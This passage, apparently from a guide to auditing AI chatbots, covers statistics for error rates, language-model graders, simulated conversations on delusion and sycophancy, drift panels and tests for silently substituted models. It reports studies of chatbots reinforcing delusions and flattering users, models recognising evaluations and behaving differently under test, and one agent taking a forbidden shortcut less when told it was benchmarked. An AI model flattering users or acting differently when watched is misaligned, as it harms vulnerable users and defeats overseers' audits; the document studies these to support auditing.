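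The formula assumes the two chatbots receive unrelated prompts. Sending both the same prompts usually reduces the number needed, because a confusing rule tends to cause errors in both. If their errors had a correlation of 0.3, about 730 shared prompts would be enough. Comparing many products increases the number needed. Seven chatbots make 21 pairs, so even if all seven were equally accurate, an auditor using the 5 per cent threshold would expect about one false alarm. Dividing the threshold by 21 to prevent this raises the requirement from 1,030 prompts to nearly 2,000.

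It is tempting to reach the total by asking fewer questions several times each. Suppose an auditor asks 200 questions five times and the answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.9. The 1,000 answers are then worth:

1,000 / (1 + (5 − 1) × 0.9) = 1,000 / 4.6 ≈ 217

The 800 extra answers add about as much information as 17 new questions. Even if the auditor repeated each question a thousand times, the answers would be only as informative as those to about 222 different questions, each asked once. If the chatbot has a deadline wrong, it will mostly give the same wrong deadline when asked again.

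A correlation of 0.9 is near what auditors measure. When 14 per cent of answers are wrong, two unrelated answers agree 76 per cent of the time, so high agreement is partly due to chance. At that error rate, the websites' average agreement of 94.8 per cent would correspond to a correlation of about 0.78. The 1,000 answers would then provide as much information as 242 independent ones.

Repeating a question shows how consistently a chatbot answers it. Klem and Peters asked every question three times on the websites. For the kinds of sycophancy that a language model graded, the three replies received the same grade in 76 per cent of cases. They grouped the answers by prompt in their statistics so that repeats did not count as independent evidence. An auditor with a limited budget could repeat perhaps 50 questions and spend the rest on new ones. Errors on new questions can also share a cause.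 If a chatbot relies on an old page for Ohio, it may get several of the Ohio questions wrong.

Some designs save queries by choosing each prompt based on earlier answers. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) does this to measure whether a model treats demographic groups differently. *Betting against the simulator* (2026) does it to detect when an API secretly answers with a substitute model. Its method needed up to 61 per cent fewer queries than choosing prompts uniformly at random, because it learned to select more prompts requesting a colour, where the substitutes differed most. An audit of a chatbot's answers about voting could likewise include more questions about postal ballots once errors appeared there. The raw share of wrong answers would then be too high, so the auditor would have to weight each topic by its share of the original list.

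### Grading the answers

Software can grade a multiple-choice answer by finding the letter. Open-ended answers have to be read, and when there are thousands of them, auditors usually use another language model to grade them. The auditor gives the model the question, the correct answer, the chatbot's reply and a written grading rule, and asks for one label from a fixed list.

The grader also makes mistakes. Suppose a chatbot's true error rate is 10 per cent, and the grader misses one wrong answer in ten and marks 5 per cent of correct answers as wrong. The measured error rate will then be 9 + 4.5, or 13.5 per cent. This 3.5-point overestimate is almost as large as the difference between 10 and 14 per cent that the auditor needed 1,030 prompts to detect, and adding prompts would not remove it.

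People have to grade a sample of answers themselves to catch the software's mistakes. Wang and colleagues reviewed 1,280 graded answers by hand and agreed with the software on 98.7 per cent. They drew 100 of these at random, and the rest were answers that the software had marked wrong or could not read. The check was therefore good at finding answers wrongly marked down, but it would have missed most wrong answers that the software had passed. A random sample of both passed and failed answers would catch both kinds of mistake. Klem and Peters hid the product and the route from their two human graders so that knowing them could not influence the marks.

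Raw agreement can mislead. If two graders each mark 10 per cent of replies at random, they agree on 82 per cent of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement of 90 per cent would then give (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.44, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

Language models used as graders need to be checked against people, even when they agree with each other. When Lipphardt and colleagues asked whether Gemini's website and API replies were similar, GPT-4o and Claude Haiku agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.85 but with the human graders at only 0.30. The language models' kappas against people were lower still, from 0.04 to 0.24, when the question was which reply was more moderated. A separate classifier that the same team had trained earlier labelled 82 per cent of website replies and 58 per cent of API replies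 as moderated, several times GPT-4o's figures. GPT-4o and the classifier both found more moderation on the website, so the direction of the difference is more believable than any of the percentages.

Auditors should therefore publish a rate with the conditions under which they measured it. For the voting audit, the auditor might write that the chatbot gave wrong answers to 14 per cent of 1,030 questions on the free website between two stated dates, with a confidence interval from 12 to 16 per cent. The auditor might also report the refusal rate and the grader's mistakes in the human-checked sample. The interval accounts only for random variation in which questions were chosen and how the chatbot answered them. Grading errors, a different subscription or the previous week's version of the product can shift the rate outside that interval.

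### Longer conversations

An auditor can usually test how a chatbot answers a voting question with a single exchange. Flattery and the handling of distress can develop over an hour, so testing them requires a longer conversation. Researchers now often use a second language model to keep that conversation going.

For *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues ran 56 conversations of 20 turns with two versions of ChatGPT, 4o and 5, through both the API and the website. They used 14 opening messages about conspiracy theories, signs of mania or psychosis, and speculative ideas. Kimi K2, an openly available model, played a trusting "seeker" who was allowed to follow the chatbot into delusion but not to lead it there. For the website conversations, research assistants copied every message across by hand. Two assistants marked each reply for four harmful and four helpful behaviours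 and rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3. The table gives average scores per turn, with 95 per cent margins of error.

| Behaviour | ChatGPT-4o, API | ChatGPT-4o, website | ChatGPT-5, API | ChatGPT-5, website |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All harmful | 12.70 ± 2.90 | 7.40 ± 2.61 | 1.95 ± 1.27 | 2.26 ± 0.82 |
| All helpful | 0.29 ± 0.14 | 2.39 ± 1.41 | 5.05 ± 1.57 | 3.22 ± 1.29 |
| Reinforcing delusions | 6.59 ± 1.65 | 3.57 ± 1.39 | 1.02 ± 0.78 | 1.06 ± 0.49 |
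| Sycophancy | 1.98 ± 0.88 | 1.66 ± 0.49 | 0.77 ± 0.51 | 0.78 ± 0.33 |
| Referring to outside help | 0.02 ± 0.02 | 0.81 ± 0.73 | 1.50 ± 0.86 | 0.85 ± 0.53 |

OpenAI's documentation presented the API models as the ones behind the website, yet 4o behaved far worse through the API. With 14 conversations in each group, the difference of 5.3 in harmful behaviour has a confidence interval of roughly 1.4 to 9.2, so the direction of the difference is fairly certain but its size is not. The website and API results are indistinguishable for ChatGPT-5, and for sycophancy in either version. On the website, ChatGPT-5 clearly improved on 4o in both overall harmful behaviour and sycophancy. In August 2025, the API model behind ChatGPT-5 scored about ten times as high for harmful behaviour as for helpful behaviour, but by October its helpful score was higher.

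On the website, both versions referred users to outside help at about the same average rate, but at different points in the conversation. 4o's referrals peaked around the fourth turn and then declined, while ChatGPT-5's increased as the conversation went on. A test that stopped after the first few messages would have favoured 4o, even though its referrals declined just as the simulated user was getting deeper into trouble.

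Even the human graders often disagreed. Their kappa was 0.73 for referring someone to help, which is a concrete act, but 0.20 for sycophancy. Kirgis and colleagues report that their main results are the same whichever grader they use, but with agreement this low, small differences in sycophancy between products would be hard to trust.

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes SIM-VAIL, a system that automates the whole process. It combined five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six aims, such as seeking reassurance or permission for something risky, to make 30 simulated users. Each simulated user talked three times to each of nine models, giving 810 conversations of up to ten turns. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the users, and Claude models graded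 the replies from 1 to 10 for concerning behaviour.

The chatbot's replies became more concerning as conversations went on, most quickly with simulated users who had mania or psychosis. Its replies to simulated users without a mental-health vulnerability received much lower concern scores. The researchers then took the first reply to score 7 or more in a conversation, replaced it with a calmer one and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's later replies were less concerning for at least five turns, which is good evidence that a concerning reply contributes to later ones.

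Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the safest average score, 1.02, compared with 3.02 for GPT-5. Because Claude models had played the users and done the grading, the researchers repeated Claude's test with GPT-5 in both roles, and Claude's score rose to 1.9. That is still below GPT-5's 3.02, but the two scores came from different graders. Twenty-seven clinicians also rated individual exchanges. Their ratings correlated with the software's at 0.49 and with one another's at 0.41, so the software was about as good as a second clinician, a modest standard when clinicians differ this much. The study used only APIs. Its senior author works for Microsoft, whose Copilot was not among the products tested.

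Neither design can show how often real users meet these behaviours. SIM-VAIL's simulated users were instructed to steer the chatbot towards a failure, and the conversation could end once they judged that they had succeeded. Kimi K2's instructions forbade it to end the conversation, whereas a real person can stop chatting or phone a friend. In one exchange, it reported calling a crisis line, riding in an ambulance and arriving at hospital while still typing to ChatGPT-5, which went along with the story. The clinicians found most of SIM-VAIL's exchanges plausible, but plausible exchanges may still be rare. A model may also recognise a simulated conversation as a test and behave differently.

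A conversation of ten or twenty turns is also short. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* examined the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm, and found that chatbots described themselves as sentient much more often in longer conversations. Kirgis and colleagues used temporary chats to keep one conversation from affecting the next, so their test also excluded any effect of a chatbot's memory when the same person returns the next day.

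## Detecting silent changes and behaviour that differs under test

An error rate measured in March may no longer describe what a chatbot's users get in May, because the company may have changed the product or begun sending some requests to a different model. The rate may also have been wrong for ordinary users in March, if the model or the company treats test prompts differently from users' prompts.

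### The argument over whether GPT-4 got worse

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. GPT-4's accuracy in judging whether a number was prime fell from 84.0 per cent in March to 51.1 per cent in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6 to 76.2 per cent. Many users already believed that GPT-4 was getting worse, and some took the paper as proof.

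A critique, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, argued that the paper had found a change in behaviour, not a loss of ability. In the paper's first version, every number in the test was prime, so a model that always replied "yes" would have scored 100 per cent. The critics tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" in March and "composite" in June, so neither version was really doing the division. The code-writing test had a similar flaw, as it failed the June version's programs because of extra formatting around them, without checking whether the code itself worked.

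The revised paper deals with both points. When Chen and colleagues stripped out the formatting, the share of GPT-4's programs that passed rose from 52 per cent in March to 70 per cent in June. They also added 500 composite numbers to the prime test, and the fall from 84.0 to 51.1 per cent was measured on this mixed set. This fall may not reflect lost ability. About two thirds of the composite numbers in their range are even or end in 5. A model that spotted only those and called everything else prime would score about 84 per cent, as GPT-4 did in March, while a model that called everything composite would score 50 per cent, close to GPT-4's June result. The critics had left out composites with small factors, so this shortcut would not have worked on their test.

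An auditor usually cares about behaviour rather than capability, since a voter who gets the wrong deadline is no better off if the model could have given the right one. But the audit should claim only that the answers changed. The prime test also shows the risk of using questions that all have the same answer. If the right answer to every question is "yes, you can still register", a chatbot that becomes more cautious will appear less accurate.

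### A fixed panel of prompts

A drift test uses a fixed set of prompts, which auditors call a panel. The accounts, settings and grader should also stay the same between runs. If the grader is a language model hosted by a company, an update to the grader can look like a change in the chatbot, so running an openly available model on the auditor's own hardware is safer.

Suppose a panel of 500 voting questions gives these results:

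| | Right in May | Wrong in May |
|---|---|---|
| Right in April | 390 | 40 |
| Wrong in April | 20 | 50 |

Accuracy fell from 86 to 82 per cent. McNemar's test, a standard test for repeated answers to the same questions, uses only the prompts that flipped. With b flips from right to wrong and c from wrong to right, the statistic is:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (40 − 20)² / (40 + 20) = 400 / 60 ≈ 6.67

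If nothing had changed, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 1 per cent of the time (p ≈ 0.01). An auditor who ignored the pairing and compared 86 per cent with 82 per cent as if they came from separate sets of questions would get p ≈ 0.08 and would probably report no clear change.

Some of the 60 flips are bound to be due to chance. On an opinion survey, Chen and colleagues found that 27 per cent of GPT-3.5's answers differed between the March and June versions. When they ran each version twice, 2.8 per cent of answers differed for March and 7.0 per cent for June. On a panel of 500, those repeat-run rates would produce 14 and 35 flips even if the model had not changed. The rate Wang and colleagues found on chatbot websites would produce about 26.

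McNemar's test allows for these flips because random flips go about equally in both directions. But it can miss a change that improves as many answers as it worsens. With 30 flips each way, the statistic would be zero, even though 60 flips is well above the 35 that might occur by chance. The auditor should therefore run the panel twice on the same day to measure the normal number of flips, and report the total number of flips as well as the net change. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell by only 4.2 percentage points between March and June 2023, but 12.2 per cent of its answers changed.

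Auditors need to count refusals separately. GPT-4 answered 97.6 per cent of the opinion questions in March and 22.1 per cent in June. An auditor who checked only the political leaning of its answers would have missed this larger change.

Frequent runs also produce false alarms. A daily panel would raise about 18 a year at a threshold of 5 per cent, and three or four at 1 per cent. A single day's result like the one above is therefore a reason to run the panel again before treating it as a finding.

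Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, tested such a panel by causing drift deliberately. He fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice, varying how much of it was subtly harmful. The panel found no difference between two samples from the same unchanged model, and it reliably detected shifts of a few percentage points. Most of the noise came from the models' own variability, so adding questions improved precision more than a better grader would have. Grader bias matters less here than in a one-off audit, because it largely cancels if it is the same before and after.

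In Kaplan's results, the harmful advice changed some behaviours and not others. A single overall score would have hidden this, so a panel needs separate scores for flattery and voting errors. When one of the models reasoned step by step before answering, its answers looked normal until more than three quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. Chatbot products often switch between fast and slow modes, so a panel that covers only the slow mode could miss a change that users of the fast mode see every day.

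Testing on a regular schedule also helps to date a change. *ChatLog* (2023) tracked ChatGPT's scores on standard language tasks month by month. The scores jumped between March and April, stayed level in April and May, and jumped again between June and July, which suggests two updates rather than gradual change.

### The GPT-4o update

The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 was live for only a few days. A panel that ran every Wednesday would have tested the old version on the 23rd and the restored one on the 30th, and shown no change.

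Even a daily panel would have needed more than one account. OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users before launch, so a few accounts presumably had it early. OpenAI also withdrew the update in stages. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) cites a 29 April post in which Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said that free users had the old version back and paying users would get it later that day, so for some hours two people who both selected GPT-4o could get different models.

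Users noticed ChatGPT's sycophancy without a panel of test prompts. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that ChatGPT was supporting delusions and destructive ideas, and by Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see the problem in its own monitoring. A panel would have shown when each stage occurred and how frequent the behaviour was, but only if it included prompts that invite flattery. A panel of five hundred questions about voting would probably have missed the problem, as OpenAI's own tests did.

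OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in under a year. It admitted that it had said too little about this update in its release notes, and promised to announce even subtle updates in future. Dated announcements would let auditors run a panel just before and after each one, but auditors would still need the regular schedule to catch changes a company doesn't announce.

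### Which model answered?

A panel can show that answers changed, but not whether the same model gave them. Many companies sell access to models that others have made, and they can cut costs by serving a compressed copy, or a cheaper model altogether, under the original name. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, devised a way to check this when the original model's weights are public:

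1. Choose a set of prompts. Theirs were 25 short passages from Wikipedia in five languages, with a request to continue the text.
2. Run the original weights on a trusted computer and collect about ten continuations per prompt. Collect the same number from the API, at the same temperature.
3. Take pairs of continuations of the same prompt and compare them position by position. Their similarity is the share of positions where both have the same character.
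4. Average the similarities within the reference sample (R), within the API sample (A), and between the two (B), and compute the distance D = R + A − 2B.
5. Pool the continuations, relabel them at random many times and recompute D each time. The p-value is the share of relabellings that give a distance at least as large as the real one.

If the API serves the original model, continuations should resemble each other as much across the two samples as within them, and D will be close to zero. If R is 0.24, A is 0.28 and B is 0.18, then D is 0.16. The formula estimates the maximum mean discrepancy. It needs no answer key, so it works for tasks such as conversation, where there is no single right reply.

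In Gao and colleagues' trials with compressed or watermarked copies of open models, the test detected the alteration a median of 77.4 per cent of the time. It nearly always detected a swap for a different model, but for close relatives, such as two versions of Meta's Llama, the rate was about three quarters. The researchers then checked 31 commercial endpoints (each one model served by one provider) offering Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had released, and one of these, at Perplexity, was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 is. Each audit cost less than a dollar. One of the three researchers co-founded Together AI, a provider whose endpoints all passed. They disclosed this and said that no provider saw the results before publication.

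A failed test shows that an endpoint's behaviour differs, but not that the difference is harmful. The provider may have compressed the model badly or added a harmless watermark. On coding problems, larger distances were only moderately associated with larger gaps in accuracy (R² = 0.39).

Later methods made such checks cheaper or more sensitive. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) takes only one reply per prompt from the API and ranks it against many from the original model. If the two models are the same, the API's reply is equally likely to take any rank. The test still requires the original model's weights.

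In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) compare an endpoint's current output with its earlier output. They send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to the likeliest next tokens. These values vary between requests, so the test averages them for each token over repeated requests in two periods, then takes the mean absolute difference between the periods. To judge whether that difference is larger than chance would produce, it randomly reassigns the responses between the periods and recalculates. The test could detect a single step of further training. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks for a year would cost 14 cents, compared with $146 for Model Equality Testing.

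The team watched 189 endpoints for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. Nobody has confirmed any of them. Of the four providers known to have been asked about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware. Only 23 per cent of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a large gateway to many providers, return the probabilities the method needs.

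Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, got round that restriction by looking for prompts where the model's two likeliest first tokens are almost exactly tied. At a temperature near zero, most prompts produce the same first token every time, even after a small change to the model. When two tokens are tied, the output alternates between them, and even a tiny change to the model can make it produce the same one every time. To find such prompts, the auditor sends many random ones three times each and keeps those that gave more than one answer. The method needs only the text of the reply, and in tests on altered models it performed about as well as tracking the probabilities.

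### When the weights are secret

Nobody outside OpenAI, Anthropic or Google can run the original weights of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, so an auditor cannot confirm that a product runs the model its maker names. The auditor can only compare the product with its own past behaviour or with the company's official API. A comparison with past behaviour can reveal a change, but if the company was already serving a cheaper model when testing began, the auditor will treat that model as the baseline.

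The official API works well as a reference for checking resellers. *KBF* (2026) uses questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, where the model tends to repeat the same wrong answers. Across 16 endpoints, the method caught all 155 substitutions it was tested on and raised no false alarms. But when the company itself is under audit, it controls both the reference and the system being checked. The comparison can also flag honest differences. *CertClaim* (2026) notes that several of these tests mistake a change in a provider's configuration for a different model, and a chatbot's website and API normally differ in configuration.

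Websites also lack the controls these methods depend on. An ordinary user cannot set the temperature, request a single token or read the probabilities. If the system prompt includes today's date, a sufficiently sensitive test might report a change every day even when the model is the same. For the website, a set of realistic questions is less sensitive but easier to interpret.

Partial changes are even harder to detect. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues recount that infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 degraded up to 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and went undetected for weeks. If a fault affecting 16 per cent of requests raised the error rate on those requests by 25 percentage points, the overall error rate would rise by only 4 points. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) designed a test for partial changes. It prompts a service for random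 numbers or strings, which different models produce in recognisably different ways, and estimates what share of requests goes to another model.

That approach assumes that routing doesn't depend on what the user writes, but it can, as ChatGPT's safety routing shows. In early September 2025, OpenAI announced that it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. Later that month, users who had chosen GPT-4o complained that ChatGPT was switching them to another model partway through emotional conversations. OpenAI then confirmed that it was testing the routing. It said that the routing worked message by message and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

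Requests for random numbers and plain voting questions would not have triggered this switch. An auditor could test for it by sending pairs of messages that ask for a registration deadline, with one message in each pair first mentioning not having slept for days. A consistent difference in style or response time would suggest a second model, although one model may also write differently to someone in distress. ChatGPT's own answer about which model is active is only a company claim. An auditor studying distress should also label replies carefully, because a set labelled "GPT-4o" might have come largely from a different model. The results should still include the rerouted replies, because they are what users receive.

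### Behaviour under test

A company could treat an auditor's requests differently from other users'. A prompt of just "x" sent every hour is easy to recognise, and Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues acknowledge that a provider could return stored answers to it, though they expect the risk to its reputation to be a deterrent. Auditors can make their requests harder to recognise by using several ordinary accounts and varying the wording and timing of part of the panel. A clean result still does not prove good faith, because in the experiment by Goyal and colleagues, outputs alone gave no sign that answers had been manipulated.

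The model may also react to a test without the company intending it. Needham and colleagues (2025) found that models can often tell when someone is testing them. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 per cent of interactions, according to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*. An auditor who searches the replies for remarks about being tested will therefore miss most cases. The institute's later report, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), finds that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

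A model can recognise a test without behaving differently in it. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) studied six models working as agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves. All six behaved less safely in evaluations than in comparable real use, the opposite of what people usually fear. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was measuring changed the results substantially, improving them if the description was correct and worsening them if it was not.

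In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line lowered the previous version's rate only from 57 to 53 per cent. Despite first appearances, this fits Hsu and Arnesen's result, because the line reveals what the test is about as well as that it is a test. The experiment covers one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

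These were agents, not chatbots, so the sizes of the effects don't carry over to everyday conversation. How much test awareness matters there probably depends on the question. A chatbot that picks up signs of a test still has to look up Ohio's registration deadline, though it might search more carefully. It could much more easily hold back praise or add a helpline number. Test awareness is therefore more likely to distort audits of flattery and responses to distress than audits of facts, especially when the prompts make their purpose obvious.

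An auditor can check whether a chatbot behaves differently under test by sending the same requests in two styles, one like a benchmark and one like a hurried message from a phone, and comparing the results. Kaplan did a similar check on his panel and found that answers to the questions that looked most like tests drifted no less than answers to the others. This is reassuring about his two small models, but the check can't rule out a model that recognises both styles as tests.

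Test recognition can also distort comparisons over time. Claude Opus 4.6 had a recognition rate of 80 per cent, up from 72 per cent for its predecessor. If a newer version recognises more tests and flatters less only in those, a panel will record an improvement that users never see. Prompts taken from real conversations are less likely to be recognised as tests.

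## Collecting real conversations from users

A test in which auditors write 500 questions about voting can show how many answers were wrong, but not whether people ask chatbots about voting, how long they keep talking, or how often a wrong answer reaches someone. The NYU Center for Social Media & Politics, in *Beyond Red Teaming*, raises the same objection to red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Red teaming shows what a product can do, but not who uses it, why, or with what effects.

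Auditors can use real conversations to decide what to test. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, collected complete ChatGPT histories from users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. In each country, 55 to 64 per cent of conversations were about personal matters. Over three years, the share of conversations in which people mainly expressed themselves grew from a few per cent to roughly a fifth or more. An audit built around office tasks would miss most of these conversations.

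### Where the conversations come from

Public datasets are the easiest source to obtain, but the auditor has no control over how they were gathered. For *WildChat* (2024), Zhao, Ren and colleagues put two free chatbots, one based on GPT-3.5 and one on GPT-4, on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They recorded the conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Visitors needed no account, but had to accept a data agreement and confirm in a pop-up that their data could be published. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains a million conversations from a free website that offered 25 models and whose terms of use covered the release. Nearly half were with one open model, Vicuna-13B. Only 7,304 were with GPT-4 and 2,241 with Claude 2, so the dataset is much less useful for auditing commercial products than its size suggests.

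Both sets overrepresent technical users. Zhao and colleagues add that anonymity may attract people seeking conversations they would avoid on a service that requires registration. They ran the same OpenAI filter over several collections, and it flagged 6.05 per cent of user messages in WildChat, 3.08 per cent in a sample of LMSYS-Chat-1M and 0.16 per cent in ShareGPT, a set of conversations that ChatGPT users had chosen to share. An auditor's estimate of the rate of toxic messages could therefore vary almost fortyfold depending on the dataset.

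The WildChat chatbots used the API, so their conversations did not pass through the memory, routing and other layers that ChatGPT's own website puts between the user and the model. The models are also old, and *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) still takes its 100,000 conversations from the 2023–24 collection. A larger WildChat release runs to July 2025, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) describes huge unexplained spikes in the number of daily conversations and uses only the data from before September 2024.

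Zheng and colleagues point out that users' prompts can remain useful after the chatbot's answers are out of date, because researchers can send the prompts to other models. An auditor could send the opening messages in WildChat to current chatbots. This works less well for later messages, because the user was replying to an answer that the new chatbot may not have given.

Shared links give the auditor real ChatGPT answers, but only from conversations that somebody thought worth sharing. ShareGPT gathered about 94,000 of them through a browser extension. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu et al., 2025) reports that it was withdrawn because the conversations contained social security numbers and other personal details. In August 2025, researchers found that Google was indexing ChatGPT conversations that users had shared inadvertently, some containing passport numbers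 and medical records. Anyone could read these pages, but the users had not agreed to take part in research.

Data donation lets the auditor choose whom to ask and obtain their consent. Article 15 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right to a copy of the personal data a company holds on them. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) recruited 300 people through Prolific, a site for paid research participants, and guided them through requesting and uploading their ChatGPT histories. They paid donors $5 for their conversations and smaller sums for a survey and other files.

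Karnam and colleagues compared their donors with 300 WildChat users who also had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. Donors' conversations averaged 6.0 exchanges over 16.6 hours, compared with 2.6 exchanges over 0.4 hours in WildChat. People apparently return to the same ChatGPT conversation over days, which simulated conversations rarely imitate. The researchers also found that the share of conversations in which a user followed at least one of ChatGPT's suggestions rose from about 11 per cent to almost 50 per cent, most noticeably after the release of GPT-4o. They used GPT-4o itself to label the conversations.

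Roy Chowdhury and Garimella recruited their 300 donors through Clickworker, where people do small online tasks for pay. Two thirds of the donors were men, and only four were 65 or older. The activity threshold excluded light users, and the sample also leaves out people who use Gemini or who use AI mainly through WhatsApp.

ChatGPT's export records which model wrote each message, which helps an auditor identify replies that were rerouted to another model. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) uses the donations that Karnam and colleagues gathered to study ChatGPT's memory updates. But the files that Karnam and colleagues list don't include the system prompt or a record of which features were switched on.

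| Collection | Size | Consent | Model and settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, WildChat | 1,039,785 conversations from 204,736 IP addresses | Two agreements before the chat opened | Model recorded; no accounts or ChatGPT memory |
| Zheng and colleagues, LMSYS-Chat-1M | 1,000,000 conversations from 210,479 IP addresses | Website's terms of use | Model recorded; few other details |
| Karnam and colleagues | 138,231 conversations from 300 people | Explicit consent to a paid donation | Model recorded for each message; no full record of settings |
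| Roy Chowdhury and Garimella | 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people | Consent to a paid donation | Model information included in the export |

Auditors have the most control with a recruited panel, because they can survey its members and give them tools for collecting their chats. For *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), researchers built a browser extension that exported conversations from Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. The 237 participants who donated their logs could review and redact them before uploading. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) instead uses a commercial panel, with ChatGPT and Gemini histories from paid volunteers recruited by the data company Measure Protocol.

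A browser tool could also capture the page and visible settings as the conversation happens. The NYU Center for Social Media & Politics warns that such tools are expensive to build, can barely capture conversations on phones, and put off volunteers who don't want to install software. They can also bring legal threats, as happened to researchers studying Facebook.

### Companion chatbots and vulnerable users

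In *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), Chu, Wu and colleagues studied how companion chatbots respond to distress. They started with 553 donated transcripts, 496 from Character.AI and 57 from Replika. They removed role-play unconnected to the user's real identity and conversations with little beyond a greeting, which left 145 transcripts, 98 from Character.AI and 47 from Replika. This filter keeps fictional crises out of the results, but it may also exclude conversations in which users express real distress through a character.

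Another 386 conversations came from a separate experiment, in which 110 people talked to a chatbot running on GPT-4.1 once a week for four weeks. The chatbot had a memory of earlier sessions and a minimal system prompt, so it was not the same product as ChatGPT.

The analysis had three steps:

1. A language model put each user message into one of five categories: distress with an outside cause, distress without one, a request for help, a statement of belief, or nothing vulnerable. It put each reply into one of seven, including practical advice, follow-up questions, emotional validation, agreement with a belief, and a group combining pushback, boundary-setting and referral.
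2. The researchers counted how often each kind of reply led to each kind of user message.
3. They used inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from behaviour to the scores that would best explain it. The result is a probability for each kind of reply, π(a | s) ∝ exp Q(s, a), where s is the user's category, a is the reply's category and Q is the estimated long-run value of giving that reply.

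Simple frequencies predicted new conversations almost as well overall. The more elaborate method helped mainly with rare situations, where counts are unreliable.

When users described distress with no outside cause, the GPT-4.1 chatbot was 25 percentage points more likely to give practical advice than Character.AI and 30 points more likely than Replika. Replika mostly asked follow-up questions. Character.AI had no dominant response, possibly because the donated transcripts covered 112 characters with different settings, which the transcripts did not record. The comparison also mixes volunteers' private chats with conversations held for an experiment, so Chu and colleagues do not attribute the differences to the products alone.

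Over the four weeks, the GPT-4.1 chatbot became less likely to ask distressed users follow-up questions. The probability fell by 6.5 points a week when the distress had an outside cause and by 8.3 points when it did not. For distress without an outside cause, replies that pushed back, set boundaries or referred the user elsewhere became more common, but pushback made up only 8 per cent of the increase. This is the study's strongest finding, because it comes from comparing the same chatbot over time and a second language model reproduced it.

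The evidence that chatbots accommodate particular users is weaker. Among users describing distress with an outside cause, those strongly attached to Replika received 28 points more advice, and those attached to Character.AI received 22 points more validation. These groups were small (one Replika group had 12 conversations), and the researchers call the comparisons exploratory. Giving advice is also not obviously accommodating. Replika asked users at high psychological risk more questions and agreed with their beliefs less often, which suggests the opposite of accommodation. The grader missed about two thirds of the replies that humans had classed as pushback, boundary-setting or referral, so the study understates how often the chatbots gave such replies.

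### How many conversations a rare harm needs

The 145 companion transcripts are enough to study common kinds of reply, but not rare ones. Take a behaviour that occurs in 1 of every 1,000 conversations, such as encouraging a user to stop taking prescribed medicine. The chance that n randomly drawn conversations contain no example is 0.999ⁿ. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one, the auditor needs:

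n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995

Even if the 145 transcripts had been a random sample, they would have had only about a 14 per cent chance of including the behaviour.

Measuring the rate takes far more data than finding one example. A sample of 2,995 would contain three cases on average, and an auditor who found exactly three would have a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.2 to 2.9 per 1,000. To estimate the rate to within a quarter of its value, the auditor would need about 61 cases, or about 61,000 conversations. If software wrongly flagged 0.5 per cent of harmless conversations, a sample of 2,995 would also produce about 15 false alarms, and people would have to read all the flagged conversations to find the three real cases.

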